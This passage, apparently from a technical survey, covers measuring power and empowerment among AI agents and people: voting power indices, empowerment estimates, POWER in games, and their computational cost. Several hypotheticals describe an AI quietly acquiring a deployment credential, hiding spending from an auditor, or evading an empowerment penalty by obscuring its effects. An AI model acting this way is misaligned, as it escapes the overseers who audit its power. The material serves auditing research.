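Yang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of assistant treated the bystander's movements differently. For an assistant trying to get the user to a particular goal, a moving bystander interferes with the plan. This assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user, which removed the interference.

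An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment scores each state by simulating possible futures in which the bystander moves at random. The score already allows for the bystander getting in the way, so the assistant has less reason to freeze the bystander. This explanation works only if the simulated bystander keeps moving after a freeze. If the simulation kept the bystander still, freezing would make the user's channel less noisy and could raise the score.

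The choice of reference policy may also help explain the 27%. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's empowerment under the reference policy. An assistant that seldom freezes anyone then looks good by comparison.

The algorithm that estimates empowerment also departs from the definition. It gives each possible first action equal probability, then has all three agents move at random for the remaining steps. The estimate therefore reflects what the assistant has already done, but not what it is about to do. For example, if the assistant always freezes a bystander who approaches the user, a bystander two cells away has less influence than the estimate shows.

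### Counting the bystander too

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using a separate set of 110 layouts in which people must pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 (96%) of these layouts. The highest rate for that objective in the main experiment was 56%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of layouts.

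Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander reached its goals more often and the user less often.

The sum weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues note that no way of setting the weights is objectively correct. The assistant would also need information about the actions open to every bystander, which may be unrealistic in a crowd. The simulated people never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas real people who were repeatedly blocked might avoid it, complain or switch it off.

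### Does one agent's gain have to be another's loss?

Because Shapley-Shubik values sum to one by construction, a fall in people's indices when an AI's rises can't show that they have lost influence.

Suppose an AI and two people must all agree to pass a proposal. They then change the rule so that the AI needs only one of the people.

| | Before: all three must agree | After: the AI and one person |
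|---|---|---|
| AI's Shapley-Shubik index | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each person's Shapley-Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| AI's Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Each person's Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each person's index halves, but each is as likely as before to decide the outcome. Neither can veto a proposal any more, though each is more likely to be able to rescue one that would otherwise fail. Coleman's separate measures of blocking and initiating show both the loss and the gain. If an index is scaled so that all voters' shares sum to one, this exchange looks the same as a plain loss.

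Agents' empowerments don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the AI controls one pump and a resident controls another, each has 1 bit, and the resident still has 1 bit if the AI is given a third pump. In one layout that Yang and colleagues tested, the assistant that maximised the sum left both people with more empowerment than a random assistant did.

When two agents act on the same thing, their scores can add up to more bits than the thing can carry. The stairwell light can only be on or off, so it carries at most 1 bit. If we score each person at the switches as if the other leaves their switch alone, each has 1 bit, for a total of 2. If we assume instead that the other flips their switch at random, neither has any.

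The total influence that agents can use at the same time is limited. Capdepuy and colleagues explain that the rates at which two agents send information into the same state can't add up to more than the information the state carries about both agents' actions. For the light, this total is at most 1 bit, so if the AI uses all of it, the person has none. An AI's gain therefore takes influence from people when they compete over the same limited part of the world, but not when the gain comes from something new that the AI can control. An auditor has to calculate the people's empowerment separately to find out which has happened.

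Stavrianos, working with Turner, proved a result about POWER, Turner's measure of how well an agent could do across many goals. With several players, a player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get if everyone else kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. The theorem covers *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so that one player's gain is another's loss. In these games,

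total POWER ≥ c,

and the two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium.

With their current strategies, the players' expected rewards add up to c. Each player's POWER is at least its current expected reward, since it could keep its current strategy. Total POWER is therefore at least c, and higher if any player could do better by changing its strategy.

Suppose an AI agent hides spending in one of two accounts, and an auditor can check only one. The auditor gets a reward of 1 if she finds the spending, and otherwise the agent gets 1.

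| Agent hides spending in | Auditor checks | Agent's POWER | Auditor's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first account | Always the second | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either, at random | Always the second | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Either, at random | Either, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row the auditor never finds anything, but her POWER is 1 because she would succeed every time if she checked the other account. When the AI starts choosing at random, her POWER halves and the AI's stays the same. Someone who tracked only the AI's POWER would see no change, even though the auditor could no longer exploit its predictable habit.

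When a reader commented that the theorem seemed fairly obvious, Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected total POWER to be constant in every such game, whether or not the players played well. Stavrianos draws the broader lesson that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities. But the proof requires the players' interests to be completely opposed, which is rarely true of an AI system and the people it works for.

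At the other extreme, all players want the same thing, and Stavrianos suspects that everyone can then have as much POWER as in their own best case. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a more general link between how well agents' goals match and how scarce POWER is.

But agents who share a goal can still have low POWER. Suppose two engineers both want to restart a pump, which requires each of them to turn a key. If neither turns a key, they are in a Nash equilibrium where both have zero POWER, because neither can start the pump alone. If both turn their keys, each has a POWER of 1. An AI that helped them coordinate would increase the POWER of both, while one that kept them from communicating could leave both with none, even if its goal were also to restart the pump.

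## Can voting power indices be applied to agents that act over time?

A voting power index measures the power that a fixed set of rules gives each voter. An AI agent that accumulates power changes the rules, for example by getting a new permission, so one index value can't show what the agent has done.

Suppose a company deploys a piece of software only if an AI agent and at least one of two human operators approve it. The winning coalitions are the same as in the vote between Ann, Bob and Cat, with the AI in Ann's place, so the AI's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 3/4 and its Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3. If the AI can't see the operators' decisions, its refusal always stops deployment and its approval leads to deployment three times in four. The link from its decision to the outcome is then a Z-channel with a capacity of 0.56 bits.

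The AI then obtains a credential that lets it deploy software alone.

| | AI, before → after | Each operator, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf measure | 0.75 → 1 | 0.25 → 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 0.67 → 1 | 0.17 → 0 |
| Blind empowerment | 0.56 → 1 bit | 0.05 → 0 bits |

The accumulation is the change in the AI's index between the two games, so an auditor has to calculate the index for both. Napel counts this kind of comparison among the ordinary uses of an index, which can identify who gains and who loses from a rule change. But the figures would be the same if the operators had granted the credential on purpose. An auditor also can't use them to foresee the change, because the day before, the AI's measure is 3/4 whether the credential is locked away or one command would fetch it.

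Empowerment differs between those two situations if the horizon is long enough. If the AI can take the credential in week one and deploy in week two, its two-week empowerment over deployment is 1 bit from the start. Taking the credential doesn't raise this score, because it already included that possibility.

### Turning a Markov game into a voting game

An index needs a *coalition function*, which gives every coalition a value. A Markov game doesn't come with one, but you can build it:

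1. Choose an outcome, such as the software being deployed by the end of the month.
2. Treat the members of each coalition as one player who shares information and coordinates.
3. Give the coalition a value for how far it can affect the outcome, under some assumption about everyone else.
4. Average what each agent adds to the coalitions it could join, using Shapley or Banzhaf weights.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes how research on responsibility, the study of who could have prevented an outcome, also deals with coalitions first and individuals second.

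The strictest way to value a coalition is by what it can force whatever the other players do. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives an example with three players who want to avoid a mismatch between two coins. Player 1 chooses between two versions of the game. In the first, players 2 and 3 each pick a side without seeing the other's choice. In the second, a random toss replaces player 2's choice, and player 3 sees the result before picking.

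No player can rule out a mismatch alone. Players 1 and 3 can rule it out together by choosing the second version and copying the toss. Players 2 and 3 can too, by coordinating in the first version and copying the toss in the second. Players 1 and 2 can't, because player 3 may pick the wrong side. The winning coalitions are therefore the same as in the deployment example, with player 3 in the AI's place, so player 3's Shapley value is 2/3 even though the game involves no voting.

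Baier and colleagues also connect this forward-looking power to judgments made in hindsight. If players remember what they have seen and done, a coalition can rule out an outcome in advance exactly when some group within it had the chance and the knowledge to avoid the outcome in every course of events that ends there. An auditor would have to check every possible course of events, but a log contains only the ones that happened. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) starts from a single run and applies the Shapley value to the system's states instead of to agents, which helps locate the points where a different choice would have mattered.

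A coalition's value can also depend on a forecast of how the other agents will act. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, assume that everyone outside the coalition keeps to their actual policies. They define the coalition's value as the most it could have added to the team's expected reward by acting differently.

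Suppose deployment is worth 1 to the team and nobody approves it. The AI and either operator together could have raised the reward from 0 to 1, but no member could have done so alone, and neither could the two operators without the AI. With Banzhaf weights, the AI gets 0.75 units of blame and each operator gets 0.25, a total of 1.25 for a shortfall of 1, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call over-blaming. Shapley values add up to 1, but they assign the AI two-thirds of the blame for a shortfall that it couldn't have reduced by itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that an agent's Shapley blame can rise when it switches to a better policy while the others keep theirs, which would be awkward if blame were used as a penalty.

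This coalition function measures missed improvements rather than power. If everyone approves and the software is deployed, nobody could have done better, so everyone scores zero, even though the AI could have stopped the deployment. One fix is to score a coalition by the gap between the highest and lowest chances of deployment it could bring about, given the forecast.

Another option is the coalition's joint empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from its members' combined actions to the outcome. Both this and the high-minus-low repair are proposals, not established measures. The forecast in the table is that the AI approves half the time and each operator approves nine times in ten. For joint empowerment, the vote of each agent outside the coalition is decided by a coin toss.

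| What the coalition gets credit for | AI alone | One operator | Both operators | AI and one operator | AI's Shapley value | AI's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Gap in the chance of deployment, given the forecast | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Joint empowerment, in bits | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

### What each choice hides

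Measuring only what an agent can force leaves out the power that people hand over out of habit. Suppose the AI may request the credential in week one, either operator can refuse, and the deployment decision comes in week two. A hostile operator would refuse, so the AI alone can't force deployment and its Shapley value stays at 2/3. But suppose each operator refuses only one request in twenty and approves half of all deployments. The AI then gets the credential 90% of the time and can bring about deployment with probability 0.98, compared with 0.75 if it never asks.

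A forecast captures this, but it leaves out safeguards that operators could use but don't, such as refusing every request. Like a single agent's empowerment, joint empowerment doesn't show which result the coalition can get, and it can count trivial differences as power.

Averaging also loses information. The AI alone can guarantee that the software is *not* deployed. If step 1 uses that outcome instead, the AI by itself becomes a winning coalition, but its two averages are still 2/3 and 3/4. An auditor should therefore look at the coalition values before averaging them, although the number of values doubles with every extra agent.

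All three versions assume that members of a coalition coordinate perfectly, even if they have never spoken. They also depend on the outcome chosen at the start. If that outcome concerns the software, an agent that can cut off a town's water scores zero if it has no say over the software.

Machine learning researchers already use Shapley averaging in Markov games to measure how much each agent contributes to a team. *SHAQ* (2021) and *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) define a *Markov Shapley value* that splits a team's best possible long-run reward among its members. Because it divides a single reward, it suits a team with a common reward better than it suits an AI system and people who want different things.

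### Votes that people can take back

An agent can also gain power when other people delegate their votes to it. In *liquid democracy*, voters can cast their own votes or delegate them to someone else, who can delegate them again. Once the delegations are settled, an ordinary voting power index assigns all the power to those who cast the votes.

Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, propose a *delegative Banzhaf index* that also gives power to the people who delegate. A delegated vote counts towards a coalition only if the coalition includes the delegator, the final voter and everyone in between. They compare two ways in which four people with one vote each could all end up delegating to the fourth, when a proposal needs three votes:

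| Person | Chain: 1 delegates to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 | Direct: 1, 2 and 3 each delegate to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both cases the fourth person casts all four votes and has an ordinary Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1. The delegative index is lower because it allows for the others withdrawing their delegations. In the chain, the third person could take away three of the four votes, so the fourth has no more power than the third. If the fourth person were an AI system voting on behalf of people who have stopped paying attention, the ordinary figure of 1 would be a more accurate measure of its power.

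Zhang and Grossi then let the agents seek power. Each agent chooses to vote or delegate, whichever maximises its own delegative index multiplied by the accuracy of whoever finally casts its vote. At least one stable pattern of delegations exists if any agent may delegate to any other, but there may be none if agents can delegate only to their neighbours in a network.

In simulations with 30 agents, those that cared more about power delegated less, and power ended up more evenly spread. The model almost guarantees this result because delegating can never increase the delegator's own power and an agent cannot persuade others to delegate to it. The only way for an agent to seek power is therefore to keep its own vote. An AI agent that could ask for proxies, or offer something in return for them, might well produce the opposite result.

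An auditor may also want to measure voting power before anyone has delegated. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) models voters who each either vote by coin toss or delegate to someone at random. The more likely people are to delegate, the more power an average voter has, and the smaller the gap between the strongest and the weakest. Nobody has zero power, because everyone else might delegate to them. If people may delegate only to a fixed list of proxies, more delegation instead raises the proxies' power and lowers everyone else's, and each proxy has more power when the list is short. A rule that let people delegate only to two or three AI models would be an example.

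### Knowing what the others need to know

*Scientia Potentia Est* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2011) applies the indices to information. A coalition wins if its members could establish a given fact by pooling what they know. In the paper's example, M knows that a share price will rise if sales are up, and T knows that it will rise if the new chief executive has signed a contract. W knows that sales are up and that the contract is signed, but not how either affects the price.

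W can work out that the price will rise if either M or T helps, but M and T can't work it out without W. The winning coalitions are the same as in the deployment example, so W's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 3/4 and its Shapley-Shubik index is 2/3.

An agent can gain power here without anyone granting it a permission. If W learns that higher sales raise the price, W can reach the conclusion alone. W's measure then goes to 1 and the others' fall to 0, as they did when the AI got the credential. An AI agent might make such a gain in an afternoon by reading a company's documents, and a list of its access rights would not change.

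The index measures only the power to find something out. It assumes that members of a coalition truthfully share what they know, so it doesn't measure what an agent could do by withholding or distorting information, as the town's agent could in its briefing papers. It also gives everyone zero if the claim is false, although an agent that can make people believe a false claim may have a great deal of power.

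### Control through others

Suppose one of the two operators is really a program that follows the AI's instructions. The deployment rule is the same, but the AI can now deploy software alone.

Economists deal with the same problem when companies own shares in each other. Karos and Peters (2015), in *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures*, first list which coalitions directly control each company and then add indirect control. If a coalition controls some companies and could control another with their help, it controls that one too. They repeat this step until it adds nothing new. In the deployment example, the AI controls the program, and the two together control deployment, so one step shows that the AI controls deployment.

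Their index then treats control of each company as a separate voting game. It adds up an agent's Shapley-Shubik values across all these games and subtracts 1 if others control the agent. The scores sum to zero, so again one agent's score can rise only if another's falls.

One application of the index is to Porsche and Volkswagen. At the end of 2007, the Porsche families controlled two companies outright, the holding company Porsche SE and the carmaker Porsche AG, and scored 2. By the end of 2012, Volkswagen owned the carmaker, and the families needed the support of both Qatar and the German state of Lower Saxony to control Volkswagen. Their score had fallen to 67/60, or about 1.12.

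But the families had also gained some control over Volkswagen, a much larger company, and the index counts every company equally. If an auditor applied the index to AI agents without adding weights, an agent that controlled a hundred trivial scripts would score higher than one that controlled a water supply.

Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) review other measures of this kind in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*. They point out that the classical indices were designed for single, isolated votes and work poorly when owners hold shares in each other. Measures that follow influence along a network's links have a different fault, because an agent can have many links and still lack the votes to cross a threshold.

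The *Network Power Index* combines the two approaches by simulation. It adds up shareholders' votes in random order and gives control to the shareholder whose votes take the total past a threshold such as 50%. It then traces that control along the chains of ownership and averages the results over many runs. Abeltino and colleagues criticise it for overlooking intermediaries, such as large asset managers, that pass on control without being its final source. A later measure, *Network Power Flow*, also counts the value that passes through each intermediary. An AI agent that handles approvals on behalf of many people is an intermediary too, so the Network Power Index could miss much of its influence.

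### Power over what gets proposed

Ordinary indices also leave out the power to decide what others vote on. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2004) measures a player's power by how far the outcome shifts when the player's preferences or actions change.

In one of their examples, an agenda setter proposes a policy, such as a budget, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy stays at 0 unless four of five voters accept the proposal. A voter prefers any budget up to twice their ideal to no budget, so the setter can get at most twice the second-lowest ideal among the voters. If everyone's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the setter gets exactly what it wants 62.5% of the time. In those cases, a small change in what the setter wants changes the budget by the same amount, so its power is 0.625.

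The rest of the time, the second-lowest voter sets the limit, and a small change in that voter's ideal moves the budget by twice that amount. Each voter is in this position 7.5% of the time and so has a power of 0.15. A standard index gives each voter 0.25 and the setter nothing, because the setter has no vote. An auditor who relied on that index would miss most of the influence of an AI system that drafts a council's budgets.

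The setter's 0.625 is arguably too low. When the voters limit the budget, the setter's measured power is zero, because wanting a slightly larger or smaller budget would not change the result. But if the setter had wanted a much smaller budget, it would have got it. Napel and Widgrén also allow for larger changes in preferences, though someone then has to decide which changes to consider.

They also criticise an earlier strategic index for mistaking success for power. In their example, a group of boys votes on their leader's proposals for what to do each afternoon. The leader's little brother has no say but often wants what the leader wants, so the earlier index rates him as more powerful than the boys who vote.

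Strategic measures need a model of what everyone wants and how they will respond, which an auditor may not have. The simpler indices may still be useful as a rough guide. Napel warns that they can mislead when a decision goes through several stages, but reports that standard indices gave fairly good first approximations in a later comparison of the two approaches for European Union law-making.

A proposal can also have more than two versions. Researchers have extended the indices to votes with several levels of approval and more than two possible outcomes, but the coin-toss assumption is much less appealing there. For example, Napel asks why abstaining should be as likely as voting yes.

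A more general approach uses an *effectivity function*, which lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes to which it can restrict the result. In *Effectivity and power*, Karos and Peters (2018) develop indices for these functions that take account of the issues at stake, and use the US legislative system as an example.

Suppose the AI in the deployment example also picks which version of the software to submit. By submitting version A, it can ensure that the result is either version A or no deployment. The two operators together can ensure only that nothing is deployed. An effectivity function captures this difference, but an index based only on whether software is deployed gives the AI a score of 3/4 no matter how many versions it can choose from.

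## How hard are these measures to compute?

A person can work out by hand the voting power indices for a nine-seat council, or the empowerment of an agent that takes two steps across a floor. Both calculations soon become difficult as the problem grows, because each new member doubles the number of coalitions and each new step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions.

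### Is this member powerless?

Luxembourg's lack of power under the 1958 rule was easy to spot, because the other states' votes were all even numbers and could never add up to 11. Now suppose one member has a single vote and a hundred others hold assorted ten-digit numbers of votes. To tell whether the member with one vote has any power, you have to find out whether some selection of the other numbers adds up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, and it is *NP-complete*. You can check a proposed selection quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that most experts believe to be hard. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows like a fixed power of the length of the input, rather than, say, doubling with each new member.

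Comparing the power of two members of the same council can be just as hard. The one with more votes never has less power, but the two may have equal power. A member with no votes has no power, so checking whether another member has more power than that one means checking whether the other member has any.

Calculating an index requires counting coalitions, not just finding one. Earlier researchers proved that both main indices are *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P"), according to Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*. This means they are among the hardest problems that involve counting solutions which are individually easy to check. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra themselves proved that comparing one member's power under two different rules is complete for the class PP, which contains questions about whether more than half of all possible answers pass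 an easy check. PP-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. An airline would make this comparison to learn which of two alliances would give it more say, and an auditor would make it to learn whether a reform has reduced an AI system's power.

Designing the reform is harder still. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) proves that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether adding members can change a given member's index in a desired way or keep it the same. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) proves the same about removing members, for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Even with a machine that answered PP questions instantly, you would have to search through the possible combinations of members to add or remove.

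All these results are about the worst case. Unless P = NP, which is still an open question, no method is fast on every weighted game. For many real councils, though, voting power indices are easy to compute.

### Grouping coalitions by their votes

When the numbers of votes are modest, you can avoid listing coalitions by keeping track of their totals. Take the council whose members hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal, and suppose an AI holds the 35. Start with the empty coalition, which has 0 votes. The member with 20 votes either stays out or joins, so there is now one coalition with 0 votes and one with 20. Each member with 15 votes then adds a second copy of the list, shifted up by 15. The final list is:

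| Votes of the other members | 0 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coalitions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The AI is pivotal when the others have between 16 and 50 votes, which happens in 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 of the 16 coalitions. Its Penrose-Banzhaf measure is therefore 11/16, or 0.688.

Mathematicians write the same list as a polynomial, the *generating function* (1 + x²⁰)(1 + x¹⁵)³. When you multiply it out, the number in front of x³⁰ is the number of coalitions with 30 votes. Mann and Shapley first used this method in 1962, on the US Electoral College, according to Napel. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the list must also record how many members each coalition has.

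With five members this saves little work. But with fifty members and a quota of 1,000, the list needs at most 1,000 entries, while there are more than a quadrillion coalitions. The best earlier methods took on the order of nq steps to find every member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure, where n is the number of members and q the quota, and n²q steps for the Shapley-Shubik index. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reduces these to n + q log q and nq log q. Its method builds one list for the whole council and then divides out each member's contribution, instead of starting again for each member.

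These times depend on the size of the quota, not its number of digits. If the votes are company shares with a quota of five billion, the list could have billions of entries. Rounding the holdings shortens the list but can change who has power, as it did for the members with 99, 100 and 101 votes. For a few members with huge numbers of votes, a method by Klinz and Woeginger takes on the order of n²2^(n/2) steps. With fifty members, that is about 84 billion steps, which a computer can manage.

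If a voting rule can't be written as a list of votes and a quota, you can still check every coalition one by one. Napel suggests writing each coalition as a binary number, so that 10101 stands for the coalition of the first, third and fifth members. The 27 governments in the EU's Council form 134 million coalitions, few enough for an ordinary computer to check.

### Sampling coalitions

For a larger body, you can toss a fair coin for each of the other members, check whether the AI is pivotal, and repeat. The share of trials in which it is pivotal estimates its Penrose-Banzhaf measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ after

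ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. An error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 trials, whether the council has ten members or ten thousand. Sampling random orderings gives the same guarantee for the Shapley-Shubik index. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials.

An error of 0.01 hardly matters if the true value is 0.781, but it makes the estimate useless if the true value is tiny. Suppose a council of thirty requires unanimity. Every member has a veto, but each member's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is 1/2²⁹, or about two in a billion. In 18,400 trials, a given member would almost certainly never be pivotal, so the estimate would be zero despite the veto.

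An error that shrinks with the true value would be better, but Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that approximating the Shapley-Shubik index to within any constant factor is also intractable, unless P = NP. This is partly because an estimate within a factor of two of the true value must be zero exactly when the true value is zero. Computing such an estimate would therefore also determine whether a member is powerless, which is already an NP-hard problem.

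In *InfluenceNet*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained neural networks to predict both indices from a description of the game. Training each network took 8 minutes, while sampling took 15 minutes for games with 10 agents and 50 minutes for games with 50. But the networks were trained on sampled values, with 10,000 trials per game, and Kempinski and Kachman call this sampling step a severe bottleneck for large games. The networks were also less accurate on games with a different number of agents from those in their training data. A network like this might help someone who needs an index millions of times, for example while training an agent, but counting or sampling directly is easier for a single council.

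### Finding the best mix of actions

An agent with 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, action sequences over ten steps, but on the open floor they end in only 221 different cells. If nothing is random, you can find these cells without going through every sequence. You list the cells the agent can reach after one step, then after two, and so on, and take the logarithm of the final count.

In a noisy world you have to find the best mix of sequences. The usual method is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut devised independently in the 1970s:

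1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each final state is under this mix, and treat the result as a forecast.
3. For each sequence, calculate D, the number of bits by which the forecast falls short of one made by someone who knows the sequence.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2ᴰ, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

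Probability shifts toward sequences with distinctive results. With the three buttons that open a valve, shut it, or do either at random, the forecast starts at 50:50. The first two buttons each have a D of 1 bit, because each determines whether the valve ends up open or shut, and the random button has a D of zero. Step 4 therefore doubles the probabilities of the first two before rescaling.

| Updates | Open | Shut | Random | Mutual information |
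|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 bits |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 bits |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 bits |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 bits |
| 10 | 0.4998 | 0.4998 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 bits |

You can tell how close you are at any point, because the mutual information under the current mix can't exceed empowerment and the largest D can't be below it. The second bound holds because Ji and colleagues showed that empowerment is the smallest worst-case error any forecast can achieve. After three updates, these bounds put empowerment between 0.941 bits and 1 bit. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) points out that the early work found no general rate at which the mix approaches the best one, but measuring empowerment requires only the maximum mutual information.

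The main obstacle is the size of the table that each update has to go through, not the number of updates. The table has a row for each sequence and a column for each final state, which here means 2.2 billion entries. Looking two steps further ahead makes it 35 times as large. With m sequences, the classical guarantee is an error of at most log₂(m)/t bits after t updates, so for 9.8 million sequences, an error of 0.01 bits takes at most about 2,300 updates. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) proves a bound on the number of updates that grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of log(m)/ε for an error of ε.

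The full-trajectory score that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use is easier to compute if the agent can see the state and everyone else reacts only to the current state. The directed information then splits into one term per step, so you can work backwards from the last step:

Vₜ(s) = max [I(A; S′) + average of Vₜ₊₁(S′)],

where A is the next action, S′ is the next state and the maximum runs over mixes of single actions. For ten steps on the open floor, this replaces one problem with 9.8 million inputs by 670 problems with five inputs each.

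Even this fails when there are too many states to list. Thirty pumps that are each on or off have about a billion joint states, and a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

### Estimates for larger worlds

For agents that move smoothly, Shah and colleagues avoid both lists. They treat the agent's actions as small pushes on what the system would have done anyway, and assume that the system responds in proportion to the push. They also assume that the pushes and the noise in the outcome both follow bell curves, and that the pushes have limited strength. A classical method, *water-filling*, then divides the available strength among the directions in which the agent can push.

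Suppose an agent can push two gates, the first gate responds twice as strongly, and both the noise and the total strength have a variance of 1. The best split gives 0.875 of the strength to the first gate and 0.125 to the second. Empowerment is then

½ log₂(1 + 4 × 0.875) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.125) = 1.17 bits.

With half the strength, the agent should push only the first gate, and its empowerment is 0.79 bits. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) interprets this kind of score as the volume of final states the agent can reach.

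An empowerment score depends on the assumed noise level. *C-STEP* (2026) argues that in an otherwise deterministic system, changing that level shifts every state's score by the same amount. The best state stays the best, so an agent choosing where to go can ignore the noise level. A regulator who caps empowerment at five bits has to account for it, however, because assuming noise ten times smaller adds about 3.3 bits for each dimension of the outcome.

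Because it assumes a proportional response, this method also misses thresholds. If a valve opens only when the agent pushes hard enough, a very small push does nothing and the estimate is zero. Votes have thresholds too, so the method suits physical systems such as pendulums better than voting bodies such as councils.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network, the decoder, to guess the agent's action sequence from where it started and where it ended up. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the true sequence, then

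I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q.

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the agent chooses among eight sequences with equal probability and each leads to a different state. The mutual information is then 3 bits, but a decoder that always gives the true sequence a probability of 1/2 produces an estimate of 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Mohamed and Rezende also train the mix of sequences to raise this bound. They tested the method in small worlds of up to 400 states, where they could also run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The two methods identified the same best positions, and in a layout with two rooms the estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in the exact scores.

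A *contrastive* estimate trains a network to pick the real outcome of an action from K candidates. This also gives a lower bound, which can't exceed log₂ K, so with 1,024 candidates the estimate is at most 10 bits. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment by subtracting one contrastive score from another, and the difference can be too high or too low.

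### When the estimate is too low

A lower bound is safe to use when the aim is to protect people's empowerment, since they have at least as much as the estimate, but it is dangerous when the aim is to limit an AI system, which may have more power than the estimate. If a penalty uses the decoder's 2 bits, the agent's third bit of influence goes unpenalized. Training could also lower the penalty by making the agent's effects harder for the decoder to read, without making them smaller.

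Upper bounds would be safer, but the easy ones are loose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give one that needs no model, which is that empowerment over T steps can't exceed T times log₂ of the number of actions. For ten steps on the open floor this is 23.2 bits, while the true final-state score is 7.79. For any forecast, the largest D is also an upper bound, but you have to check every sequence to be sure of finding it. If you miss it, the result may again be too low.

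Limited data makes it even harder to establish a high value. Suppose a method turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, at least 96% of the time, this bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. An agent that writes a page of text into a record could easily have hundreds of bits of influence over that record.

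To see why, suppose a million draws from a source never repeat. The sample would look much the same whether the source had a few trillion possible outcomes or infinitely many, so a method that must almost never overstate the answer has to allow for the smaller number.

This limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee, which takes the difference between two estimated entropies and can be too high or too low. You can guarantee both an upper and a lower bound if you know that there are only a few actions and outcomes, but this takes many samples. The worst-case formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) requires about 1.5 million samples to measure the mutual information between five actions and five outcomes to within 0.1 bits at 95% confidence. Those samples cover only one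 mix of actions, and computing empowerment requires finding the mix that maximizes the mutual information.

### Coalitions that have to plan

Once a council's rules are known, a computer can usually calculate or closely estimate its members' voting power indices in moments. In a Markov game, calculating the indices first requires finding the best joint plan for each coalition. Ten agents can form 1,024 coalitions, and five agents with five actions each have 3,125 possible joint actions at every step.

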